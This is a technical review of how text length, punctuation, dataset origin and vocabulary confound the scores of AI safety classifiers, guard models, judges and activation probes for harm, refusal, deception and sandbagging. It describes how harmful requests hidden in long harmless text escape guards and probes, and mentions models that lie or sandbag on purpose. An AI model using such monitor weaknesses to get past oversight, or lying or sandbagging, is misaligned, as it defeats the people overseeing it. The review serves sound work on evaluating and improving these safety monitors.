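# Length and surface-feature confounds in AI safety classifiers and monitors

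## How safety detectors are scored and how a confound gets in

Companies and researchers use automatic classifiers to decide whether a request to a language model is dangerous, whether the model refused it, whether a response contains harmful material and whether the model is lying. Such a detector takes a text, or the numbers a model computes while processing it, and returns a score or label. Researchers test detectors on examples whose correct labels they already have, and the published results are often close to perfect. A high result shows that the detector can tell the two groups of examples apart, but not which differences it relies on, because the groups may also differ in length, layout, wording, topic or origin.

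### Four kinds of detector

A refusal detector decides whether a response declined the request. The simplest are keyword rules. The rule in *SLDR* (2026), a defence against malicious fine-tuning, converts a response to lower case and counts it as a refusal if it contains any of six strings, among them "sorry", "cannot" and "it's important to". It therefore counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, and a refusal that contains none of the strings as compliance. The size of this error depends on how the tested model phrases its responses. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that a phrase rule recognised only 36% of the human-labelled refusals among responses to 50 harmful instructions, while a trained safety model recognised 84%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used XSTest, a set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look unsafe,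 and found that string matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses, while the WildGuard classifier agreed on 96.3%.

WildGuard is a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a more recent guard model, Qwen3Guard, trained on more than 1.19 million examples. Qwen3Guard labels a text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and also labels whether a response is a refusal.

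A judge does similar work without special training. It is a general language model prompted to rate or label another model's output. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, gave GPT-5 the true facts and asked it to check which of their candidate lies were lies; about a quarter of the labels changed. Judges often supply the labels researchers use to score other detectors, so any quirk in a judge's labeling carries over into the supposed ground truth. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical responses with different judge models and threshold rules, the measured rate of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

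Probes work from the inside. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or piece of a word). Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for cyber-attack requests in the input to Google's Gemini. The simplest version takes the activation vector x at each of the n tokens, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w, and averages:

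f = (1/n) Σ w·x

If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds far less compute than a second language model reading every conversation.

### From labelled examples to a score

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example (a harmful prompt, say) scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC can be computed by pairing every positive with every negative and finding the share of pairs in the right order. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested probes on sets that included 370 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. These make 185,000 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.99 would leave about 1,850 in the wrong order. Hopkins and colleagues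 prefer AUROC to accuracy because it needs no threshold. A detector that ranks examples well can still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly set.

A detector in use needs a cut-off, so its false positive rate matters. This is the share of negative examples that it flags. Where almost all traffic is harmless, even a few per cent may be too many, so some researchers fix the rate at 1% and report how many positives the detector still catches. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most positives at that rate. In Llorente-Saguer's comparison, the guard model ShieldGemma had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate. On the same prompts, WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.998 and caught over 99%.

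Both numbers depend on the set of negatives as well as the detector, so the same detector can score differently with a different set.

### Where the two classes come from

This matters more because harmful and harmless examples often come from different sources. AdvBench, a widely used attack benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests and no harmless ones, so anyone training a classifier on it has to find harmless examples elsewhere. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) had ChatGPT write them. Others use Alpaca, a collection of general-purpose instructions. *INSEP* (2026), a defence against stripping refusals out of a model, still combines sources this way. It draws harmful prompts from AdvBench and two other sets, and its chosen harmless pool is Alpaca, which it calls "topically distant".

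When the harmful prompts come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, anything that distinguishes the two datasets also distinguishes the two classes. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier using only whether a prompt ends in punctuation separates the datasets with an AUROC above 0.99. Punctuation is a surface feature, a property of the text's form that does not determine the label. Here it is also a confound, because it differs between the classes and could produce a detector's score even if the detector does not recognize harm. It counts as a shortcut only once someone has shown that a detector uses it.

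Larger benchmarks can have the same defect. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembles 17 datasets to test detectors of malicious prompts. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so identifying any of these eleven datasets is enough to label its prompts correctly. A simple classifier using features of the model's activations identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time.

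The classes can also differ in the prompts that produced them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for a lie detector on models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the lies came from models whose prompts told them to deceive; only 271 of 2,979 lies at the smaller size and 122 of 2,928 at the larger were spontaneous. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones. The pooled AUROC hides this difference because both kinds of lie are compared with the same truthful answers, which makes it the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of lies. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed on the rest would get 0.95 at the smaller size and 0.98 at the larger. The detector may be responding to the instruction, or instructed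 lies may simply be more blatant; comparing the two kinds of lie is not enough to tell which.

A confound can also get in when the two classes of text come from different models. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied detectors for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Probes caught 89% of cases when the data mixed several models, but 2% when the honest and dishonest text came from the same model. The probes also separated one model's honest text from another's.

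Some developers try to block such cues when they build the data. The Qwen Team paired the unsafe prompt "How to make a bomb" with a generated safe prompt, "How to make a cake", so that the word "make" would not indicate whether a prompt was safe. This step is sensible but partial, because "bomb" still separates the pair and would also occur in a safe question about how to report a bomb.

### How small a difference is enough

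A confound need not be as stark as a missing full stop. Suppose a feature such as length follows a normal distribution in both classes, with the same standard deviation σ, and the class means lie d standard deviations apart. Draw one positive and one negative example and subtract. The difference is also normal, with mean dσ and variance σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

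AUROC = Φ(dσ / σ√2) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The same assumptions give the share of positives caught at a 1% false positive rate, which is 1 − Φ(2.33 − d).

| Gap between means (d) | AUROC from the feature alone | Positives caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
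| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

If harmless responses average 200 tokens and harmful ones 250, with a standard deviation of 50 in each class, length alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. The two distributions overlap heavily, so a reader skimming examples could easily miss the difference.

Weak cues can also combine into a strong one. For independent features of this kind, the best weighted sum has a gap equal to the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. Four features with d = 1 combine to give d = 2, and nine give d = 3, which is enough for an AUROC of 0.98. Real surface features are correlated, so the combined gap grows more slowly, but a probe can pick them up from hundreds or thousands of activation dimensions.

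Text lengths usually have a long right tail, but the formula still holds if the logarithm of length is normal and d is measured on the log scale, because AUROC depends only on order. For a yes-or-no feature that occurs in a share p of one class and q of the other, the AUROC is ½ + (p − q)/2. For example, a mark that ends 99% of the texts in one class and 1% in the other has an AUROC of 0.99.

### Three roles of length

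When positives are longer than negatives, the reason matters as much as the size of the gap.

Length can correlate with risk only because of how the data was collected. In one dataset used in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), every risky conversation has three turns and every safe one has a single turn, so counting turns gives an AUROC of 1.0. Removing the turn count from the detector's inputs may not fix the problem. *PsychoPass* (2026) did this with 7,525 adversarial conversations, and the AUROC stayed at 0.991 because a measure of the path each conversation traces compensated for the missing feature.

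Length can also result from the property a detector is meant to find. A liar may add invented detail to make a story hold, and a harmful answer may need several paragraphs of instructions where a refusal needs two sentences. The clearest measurements come from the related problem of telling wrong answers from right ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that output length alone predicts errors in open-ended competition mathematics with AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.965, since models write more on harder problems. On multiple-choice questions the AUROCs fell to between 0.521 and 0.798, so length can be real evidence on one kind of task and weaker evidence on another.

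Finally, length can be a cue that remains useful in deployment, whatever its origin. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) scores an answer by summing a likelihood ratio over its tokens, so the score scales with the answer's length. The paper keeps this dependence deliberately and calls it "a legitimate zero-shot signal", because the method has no prior information about which model writes longer answers. Removing length changes the per-answer AUROC by at most 0.01 in all but one comparison, where it drops from 0.88 to 0.81.

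Relying on a cue is plainly an error only when the cue is an accident of data collection. The detector has then learned how someone assembled a dataset, and the cue disappears outside that dataset. A cue that holds in deployment is useful for as long as it holds, which depends on future traffic and possibly on attackers who can pad or trim their text. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, so the lengths in a training set are a poor guide to the lengths a deployed detector receives.

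Every correction for length runs into trouble when the property being detected itself affects length. Matching examples on length, comparing them within bands of similar length and subtracting length from the score all remove whatever varies with length, including the part that the lying or the harm produced. If a detector loses accuracy under such a correction, it may have relied on an accidental difference in length, or the correction may have removed good evidence. The lengths and labels look the same in both cases. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* faces this problem with hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait". Counting them predicted one model's errors with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after controlling for length, and the paper concludes that the counts were a proxy for length. That is plausible, since any word count rises in a longer text. But a hard problem could also make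 a model both hedge more and write more, and then removing length removes some of the effect of difficulty too. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the texts were produced, or running an experiment that changes only length.

### Four claims that are easily confused

"The detector is confounded" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a confound exists in the data. This can be shown without a detector, as Llorente-Saguer's punctuation test does for AdvBench and Alpaca. The test does not show that a probe trained on those prompts uses punctuation. After stripping the final punctuation marks from every prompt, Llorente-Saguer still obtained an average AUROC of 0.98 across 12 models. Other differences between the sources remained, so this result rules out only a dependence on those marks.

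To show that the detector uses the confound, researchers have to break the link between the confound and the label and see how the score changes. Lin and colleagues did this by holding the model fixed. The score fell from 89% to 2%, which is strong evidence that their probes had been identifying models.

A further claim is that the detector has no other signal. A fall to 2% comes close to showing this for those probes, but a partial fall does not. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested probes trained on the rest, the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, a real loss that still leaves most of the ranking intact. It is also hard to say which features caused the loss. Fomin identified 14 whose usefulness depended on particular datasets being in the training data, but disabling them changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points. Other features compensated, and Fomin declines to say that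 the shortcuts caused the gap.

A failed detector is weak evidence for the strongest claim, that the model does not represent the property at all. Training finds whatever separates the examples, so a detector can learn an easy confound and miss a harder signal that is also there. Lin and colleagues caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false positive rate by checking consistency across contexts, so evidence of sandbagging existed even though the probes had missed it. Hopkins and colleagues found that detectors fine-tuned from Gemma-3 scored 0.95 on the kinds of lie they had trained on but only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, while a larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with only a prompt. The Qwen3-235B result shows that the transcripts contain enough information to detect the lies, but it cannot show whether Gemma-3 represents its own lies, because it comes from a different model.

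A direction that separates harmful from harmless inputs well is not necessarily the one the model itself uses. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer of the same models in two ways and obtained two "harm" directions about 73 degrees apart, both of which separated the classes well. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), which trains probes for malicious inputs, does not claim that its probe reads "ground-truth harmfulness". Gupta and colleagues argue that claims about mechanism need an intervention, in which researchers change the candidate representation and check that the behaviour changes as predicted.

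## How text length changes a probe's or monitor's score

A probe scores every token, but flagging a text requires a single score, so a pooling rule combines the token scores into one. Some pooling rules give longer texts higher scores, while others let a short harmful passage have little effect on the score of a long text. Length can therefore change a detector's results even if its token scores are equally good at every length.

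*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tests four common rules on the same layer of one model: the mean over all tokens, the last token alone, a learned weighted average, and the highest average over any 16 consecutive tokens. Other detectors use the sum or the single highest score.

### Sums and means

Suppose the tokens of a harmless text have independent scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The sum over T tokens has mean Tμ and standard deviation σ√T. If μ is slightly above zero, the sum tends to grow with length. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, a threshold of 25 flags 0.2% of harmless 50-token texts and 87% of harmless 500-token texts.

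*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* uses a sum of this kind. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, computes the probability of an answer x after two different descriptions of the assistant, A and B. The score is

Λ = log P(x | A) − log P(x | B)

Each log probability is a sum over the answer's tokens, and the study then adds Λ over several answers. The total over 30 answers had an AUROC of 0.94 for distinguishing a model prompted to harbour a secret desire to harm the user from the same model without that prompt. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.48 when shown the answers and both candidate prompts.

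Regressing length out of Λ clearly lowered only one per-answer AUROC, from 0.88 to 0.81. That comparison was between a model told to love owls and one with no prompt, and scoring ten answers together still gave an AUROC of 1.00. Length may have mattered little because every text question asked for an answer of two or three sentences, so the lengths hardly varied.

The sum causes more trouble when someone has to set a threshold. Any constant error in Λ also adds up, and in one comparison (owls against trains) the total over 30 answers was so skewed that even its sign was unreliable. AUROC does not reflect this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

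Dividing the sum by T removes the drift. The mean of a harmless text is μ at every length, but its standard deviation is σ/√T, so short texts have more variable scores. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, work out what this does to a fixed threshold. If the threshold gives a false positive rate α at n₀ tokens, the rate at n tokens is

1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where z is the standard normal value that a share α exceeds (2.33 for 1%). A 1% rate becomes 5.0% at half the original length and 12.2% at a quarter of it. At double the length it falls to 0.05%.

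The formula assumes that the average token score does not depend on length. Janga and Zhan checked this on detectors of AI-written text, a related task. For Binoculars, which compares two language models' predictions, the average for human text stayed flat across lengths. A threshold meant to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of 10-token human passages. For a plain log-likelihood score, the same procedure flagged only 1.0%, because the average for human passages was lower at 10 tokens (−5.48) than at 200 (−3.46). *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) found a similar pattern in measures of a model's uncertainty. The summed measure rose with output length, while the per-token averages fell. Later tokens are probably easier to predict because more text precedes them. Averaging therefore does not guarantee that a score is independent of length, and the direction of the remaining error has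 to be measured.

The mean's other weakness is that it dilutes a few incriminating tokens in a long text. Suppose ordinary tokens score 0 on average, ten incriminating tokens score 4 on average, and every token carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected mean is 40/50 = 0.8 in a text of 50 tokens and 40/500 = 0.08 in a text of 500. A threshold of 0.33 gives 1% false positives at 50 tokens, and it catches nearly all of the short incriminating texts but almost none of the long ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.10, which gives 1% false positives at 500 tokens, still catches only 30% of the long ones.

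### Maximum scores and false alarms

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution because harmless tokens cannot lower a maximum, but they can raise it. Even when token scores are pure noise, the expected maximum rises with length, from about 2.5 for 100 independent standard normal scores to about 3.2 for 1,000.

For a threshold that gives a false positive rate α at T₀ tokens, the probability that a text of T tokens stays below it is (1 − α) raised to the power T/T₀. The false positive rate is therefore

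1 − (1 − α)^(T/T₀)

Suppose a monitor flags a text when any token's score crosses a threshold. If token scores are independent, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate at 100 tokens has a rate of 9.6% at 1,000 tokens and 63% at 10,000. Real token scores are correlated with their neighbours, so there are fewer independent chances to cross the threshold. If the correlation is short-range, it reduces that number by about the same factor at every length, and these rates still roughly hold.

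Resetting the threshold for each length removes the extra false alarms. Whether the mean or the maximum then works better depends on where the evidence lies. The table extends the example above, with thresholds reset to a 1% false positive rate at each length.

| Evidence in the harmful text | Pooling rule | Caught at 50 tokens | Caught at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens raised by 4 | Mean | over 99.9% | 30% |
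| Ten tokens raised by 4 | Maximum | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Every token raised by 0.3 | Mean | 42% | over 99.9% |
| Every token raised by 0.3 | Maximum | 3% | 3% |

Experiments on detecting false statements in long answers fit the localised case. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), the maximum beat the mean by 8.1 AUROC points on the Mistral-Nemo model with a 256-token limit on answers, and by 12.1 points with a 1,024-token limit. The prompts and the share of false answers also changed between the two settings, so length may not fully explain the larger gap.

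False alarms on long texts also appear in detectors that monitor a response as the model writes it. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give each token a small risk q and accumulate the risks so that the total can only rise:

R = 1 − Π(1 − q)

If q stayed at 0.001 throughout a harmless response, R would pass 0.5 after about 700 tokens. Training should lower q on harmless tokens, but it did not remove the effect of length. When Garg and colleagues sorted the safe responses to the S-Eval benchmark into fifths by length, most of the false positives were in the longest fifth, both for TRACE and for an earlier detector called Kelp. Content could explain part of this. Depending on the model, between 50% and 85% of the safe responses were refusals, which are usually short, so the longest fifth probably contained more discussion of sensitive subjects.

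One compromise is to average scores over short windows before taking the maximum. A single noisy token then counts for less, and a harmful passage is diluted only within its own window. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) averages the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows instead of using only the highest, because earlier probes raised false alarms when a few technical terms appeared in harmless biology questions. Together with a training penalty on isolated spikes, this increased the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false positive rate by 36% relative to strong earlier probes. This average still rises with the number of windows, so it too needs a threshold suited to the text's length.

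### Dilution in guard models and attention probes

A guard model reads the whole text and has no explicit pooling rule, but dilution can affect it too. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful passages inside harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 words to 32,000. As the texts got longer, the average share of harmful texts that the guards caught fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the harmful passage filled the whole text instead, the share fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless filler and a smaller part from length itself. ShieldGemma caught none of the longest texts, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard caught 69%.

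Chen and colleagues then split each text into chunks and flagged the text if the guard flagged any chunk. On their own benchmark, this method, with chunk sizes chosen by text length, raised the average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of six guards from 65 to 82. However, each additional chunk gives the guard another chance to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags each harmless chunk with 1% probability, independently of the others, it will flag 72% of harmless texts that contain 128 chunks. The benchmark probably understates this problem, because Chen and colleagues had discarded any Wikipedia passage that a set of guard models flagged.

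Attention probes compute a learned weighted average, which falls between the mean and the maximum. Extra text still dilutes the harmful tokens, but it takes more of it than with a plain mean. The probe gives each token a weight proportional to exp(a), where a is a relevance score calculated from the token's activations. Suppose ten harmful tokens have relevance 3 and all the others have 0. Each harmful token then has e³, or about 20, times the weight of each of the others. Together the ten receive 83% of the weight in a 50-token text, 29% in a 500-token text and 0.02% in a text of a million tokens.

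### Probes for Gemini on very long prompts

Google DeepMind's study of probes for Gemini, published in January 2026, shows these effects at extreme lengths. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short single prompts, and also used short prompts to choose the thresholds. The long test prompts were mostly code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the attacks had a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

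| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
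| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean probe and the attention probe missed most of the long attacks, as dilution predicts. The paper attributes the attention probe's trouble to "overtriggering on long contexts", but in its results the probe flagged no harmless long prompts and missed 88% of the attacks. When the same kind of probe used a maximum instead, it caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.9% of ordinary short ones.

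Two changes reduced both errors. The first was the windowed design, which needed no long training examples. An automated search for probe designs also found one that did nearly as well. The second change was training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts, which worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. The attention probe's original failure therefore came from its training data as well as its pooling rule. Kramár and colleagues chose the windowed design for their further experiments, though they warn that many of their results have wide error bars. They also tested only cyber-attack requests, and a request inserted into code may be easier to detect than an attack spread over a long conversation.

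### Which tokens the detector reads

The formula for a last-token score doesn't include the text length T, and the activations at the last token can draw on everything before it. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found that last-token scoring performed best across 20 domains, with an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the maximum, and 0.853 for the mean over the prompt and response together. No text was longer than 512 tokens, so the ranking may not hold for long documents.

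The drawback is that the probe's score depends on how the text ends. The punctuation difference between AdvBench and Alpaca occurs at the end of the text, where the probe reads. Length can also still affect the score indirectly, because a token limit cuts long texts off mid-sentence while short ones reach their natural ending.

An experiment with a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, shows how much it can matter which tokens a deception probe averages over. The experimenter trained probes on 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 multiple-choice answers, some deliberately wrong, from data that Apollo Research had used with its own deception probe. Each answer appeared both in its original form, which included reasoning, and as a single sentence stating only the chosen option. One probe averaged the activations over the whole response, and another averaged only the last four tokens.

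| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answer | AUROC, one-sentence answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The experimenter chose the four-token window and the main measure, the difference between the two changes, before testing this model. The difference was 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Correcting an error in how the code split some training responses lowered it to 0.395.

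The same rewriting therefore improved one probe's ranking and worsened the other's, although both probes performed poorly. Three of the four AUROCs are below 0.5, which means the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The experiment cannot isolate length or format as the cause, because the one-sentence version also removed the reasoning the original labels were based on, and each pooling rule had a separately trained probe. The result may also be specific to Llama models, since the rewriting hardly changed the whole-response score in an exploratory test on Gemma-2-9B.

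## Baselines that see only length or word counts

A pooling rule can make a detector's score depend on length, but this dependence inflates a published result only if the classes also differ in length. The easiest check is to build a second detector that uses only the suspected cue and score it on the same examples.

### Running the test and reading the result

A baseline that uses a single number, such as a token count or a turn count, needs little training. The researcher ranks the test examples by that number and computes the AUROC. The training data is used only to decide whether longer texts should count as positive. If the positives include both the shortest and the longest texts, this ranking can give an AUROC of 0.5 even though length separates the classes well. A small classifier trained on length will do better in that case.

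A word-count baseline, or bag of words, records how often each word occurs in a text and ignores word order. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. A common variant, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. These models have thousands of weights and can memorise their training examples, so they need the same training and test splits as the detector. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) trained a word-count model on excerpts from books and got an AUROC of 0.914 on held-out excerpts. When they also split the data so that no author appeared in both halves, the AUROC fell to 0.803, so part of the first score came from recognising authors and their characters.

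A strong baseline, like the punctuation test on AdvBench and Alpaca, shows that a detector could separate the classes by a surface feature, but not that it does. A detector that beats the baseline may still rely on that feature. Suppose length separates the classes by one standard deviation, which gives a length-only baseline an AUROC of 0.76. A detector that combines length with an equally strong, independent signal from the content will reach 0.84. If it is then tested on classes with the same length distribution, its AUROC drops to 0.69, because length now adds only noise. A detector that used only the content would score 0.76 on both datasets, so it would tie with the baseline on the first without using length at all.

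A baseline can rule out only the cues it uses. On OmniCompliance, a set of cases about whether conduct broke a regulation, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.566, while a model using counts of individual words had 0.896. *HalluTracer* (2026) reports length-only AUROCs of 0.555, 0.523 and 0.528 on three sets of true and false statements, at least 25 points below its truthfulness probe on every model. These results are good evidence that length doesn't explain the probe's performance, but they don't test whether vocabulary does.

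### Turn counts on CoSafe

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, published in July 2026, proposes detectors for conversations that become harmful gradually. One of its test sets is CoSafe, the dataset mentioned earlier, in which turn count alone separates the classes because all 750 positives have three user turns and all 1,050 negatives have one. Many of the negatives are direct attacks, so the set compares gradual attacks with immediate ones. GPT-4o-mini, prompted to judge the full transcripts, had an AUROC of only 0.659.

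The simplest detector in the study is a weighted sum of three signals: how far the conversation has drifted from its opening, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether refusals are becoming rarer. Its AUROC on CoSafe was 0.9999. The negatives were single-turn conversations, which cannot drift, and their scores averaged 0.000. Without the drift signal, the AUROC fell to 0.79.

The researchers then kept the 750 positives and replaced the negatives with 132 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared chats, that also had three user turns each. The last column below gives the share of the new negatives flagged at a threshold meant to catch 90% of the positives.

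| Score | AUROC on CoSafe | AUROC with equal turn counts | Negatives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn count | 1.000 | about 0.50 | n/a |
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.9999 | 0.083 | 98% |
| Learned network | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Learned network with a length penalty | 1.000 | 0.992 | 45% |

An AUROC of 0.083 means the weighted sum ranked the harmless chat above the attack in about 92% of pairs. Ordinary users change the subject more than someone working towards a harmful request, so when turn counts were equal, the drift signal tended to be higher for harmless chats than for attacks.

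The two learned networks kept their high AUROCs, but the flagged shares are inconsistent with those scores. A detector with an AUROC of 1.0 can separate the classes perfectly at some threshold, and one that must flag 45% of negatives to catch 90% of positives cannot have an AUROC above 0.96. The two columns probably use different thresholds or different summaries of each conversation. The networks may also have scored well by telling CoSafe's writing from ShareGPT's, since the new negatives come from a different source than the positives.

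Another test in the same study is more persuasive. The researchers trained the length-penalized network only on synthetic conversations, with eight user turns in both classes, and tested it on the CoSafe positives against 222 three-turn ShareGPT chats. Its AUROC was 0.919, although it could not have learned from its training data to rely on turn count or to tell those two sources apart. On the same test, the guard models Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 had AUROCs of 0.997 and 0.695.

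Equal turn counts did not remove every cue from the synthetic conversations, which came from a small set of templates. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the templates, the AUROC of the network with the length penalty fell from 0.993 to 0.829, while the AUROC of the network without the penalty rose from 0.881 to 0.931. The dependence on template wording therefore varied with the network's training.

### Word counts on safety benchmarks

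No survey seems to have counted how many detector papers report a length or word-count baseline. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) reports that on many public safety datasets, the label can be predicted from the words alone. On some, a probe trained on only 32 examples reached a near-perfect AUROC. Wu and Wei therefore built six new datasets of paired examples that differ only in the part that determines the label.

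*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tested a word-count baseline on seven public benchmarks for regulatory and policy compliance. The baseline's input left out the rule that each case was supposed to be judged against. The paper compared this baseline with a probe, which is a single direction in a model's activations, computed from a few labelled pairs of examples.

| Benchmark | Word counts | Probe |
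|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 |

The audit classes the first four as unusable for testing whether a detector applies a rule. OmniCompliance shows why the problem is hard to fix. Each of its cases originally included an outcome field that gave the answer, such as a fine for privacy violations. Deleting the field lowered the probe's average AUROC only from 0.968 to 0.952, because the description of the case still indicated the result. According to the audit, this is likely wherever the label is set before the text is written, since a writer who knows the answer tends to use words that hint at it.

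The same audit also tested the probe and a TF-IDF model on eleven sources held out from training. Both had an average AUROC of 0.728, but their scores on some sources differed widely. The probe did better on five sources, including OmniCompliance (0.783 to 0.523), and TF-IDF did better on six, including a set of legal questions (0.865 to 0.549). Because the two detectors succeed on such different data, they are probably not using the same cue.

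A high score from a word-count baseline is harder to interpret than one from a length baseline, because words carry content. A request that contains "counterfeit money" may be harmful in part because of what those words mean, so a model that picks them up is not exploiting an accident of formatting. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) separates learning keywords from recognizing harm by changing the test data. Its TF-IDF baselines did well on some standard safety benchmarks, especially where the same distinctive keywords appeared in training and test sets. They did much worse when the researchers held keywords out of training or gave both classes similar vocabulary. A baseline that fails this way has learned a list of words, which the original benchmark could not distinguish from an understanding of harm.

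Word counts sometimes perform much worse than probes. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trained probes on the internal state of safety classifiers to find the classifiers' own mistakes. In response to a published criticism that models using short word sequences detect malicious inputs about as well as probes do, the study compared its probes with a model using the same kind of text features. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while the text-feature model caught between 7% and 56%. The smallest gap was 21.6 percentage points. Because these probes looked for the classifier's errors, the result does not answer the criticism for probes that look for harmful requests.

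### Length and hallucination

The most detailed comparisons with length come from research on hallucination, where a model states something false or unsupported. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested published detectors and compared them with three statistics that use only the number of tokens. The test data were answers that Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave to questions from three datasets. The detectors included perplexity, which measures how improbable an answer was under the model that produced it, and semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Eigenscore, another of the detectors, makes a similar measurement using the model's activations.

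| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Averaged over the three datasets, the best detector's AUROC was higher than the best length statistic's by 0.03 on Llama and 0.02 on Mistral, with GPT-4o-mini judging which answers were correct. The length statistics were less reliable than these gaps suggest, because the one that did best on Llama did worst on Mistral.

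Eigenscore also correlated with answer length, at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. The study suggests that such methods may mainly detect variation in length, but the correlations would also arise if models gave longer and more varied answers when uncertain.

Length can also affect the labels. Earlier work often labelled an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was below 0.3. Because the references were short, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below that threshold, whether or not they were accurate. A detector that responds to length can therefore score well by predicting the labelling rule. On one dataset with Mistral, Eigenscore had an AUROC of 0.873 with ROUGE labels and 0.669 with labels from GPT-4o-mini. In a controlled test, the researchers repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers without changing any facts.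 With up to four repetitions, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964. A length-only baseline would also score well on such data, so the labels should be fixed before the detector is faulted.

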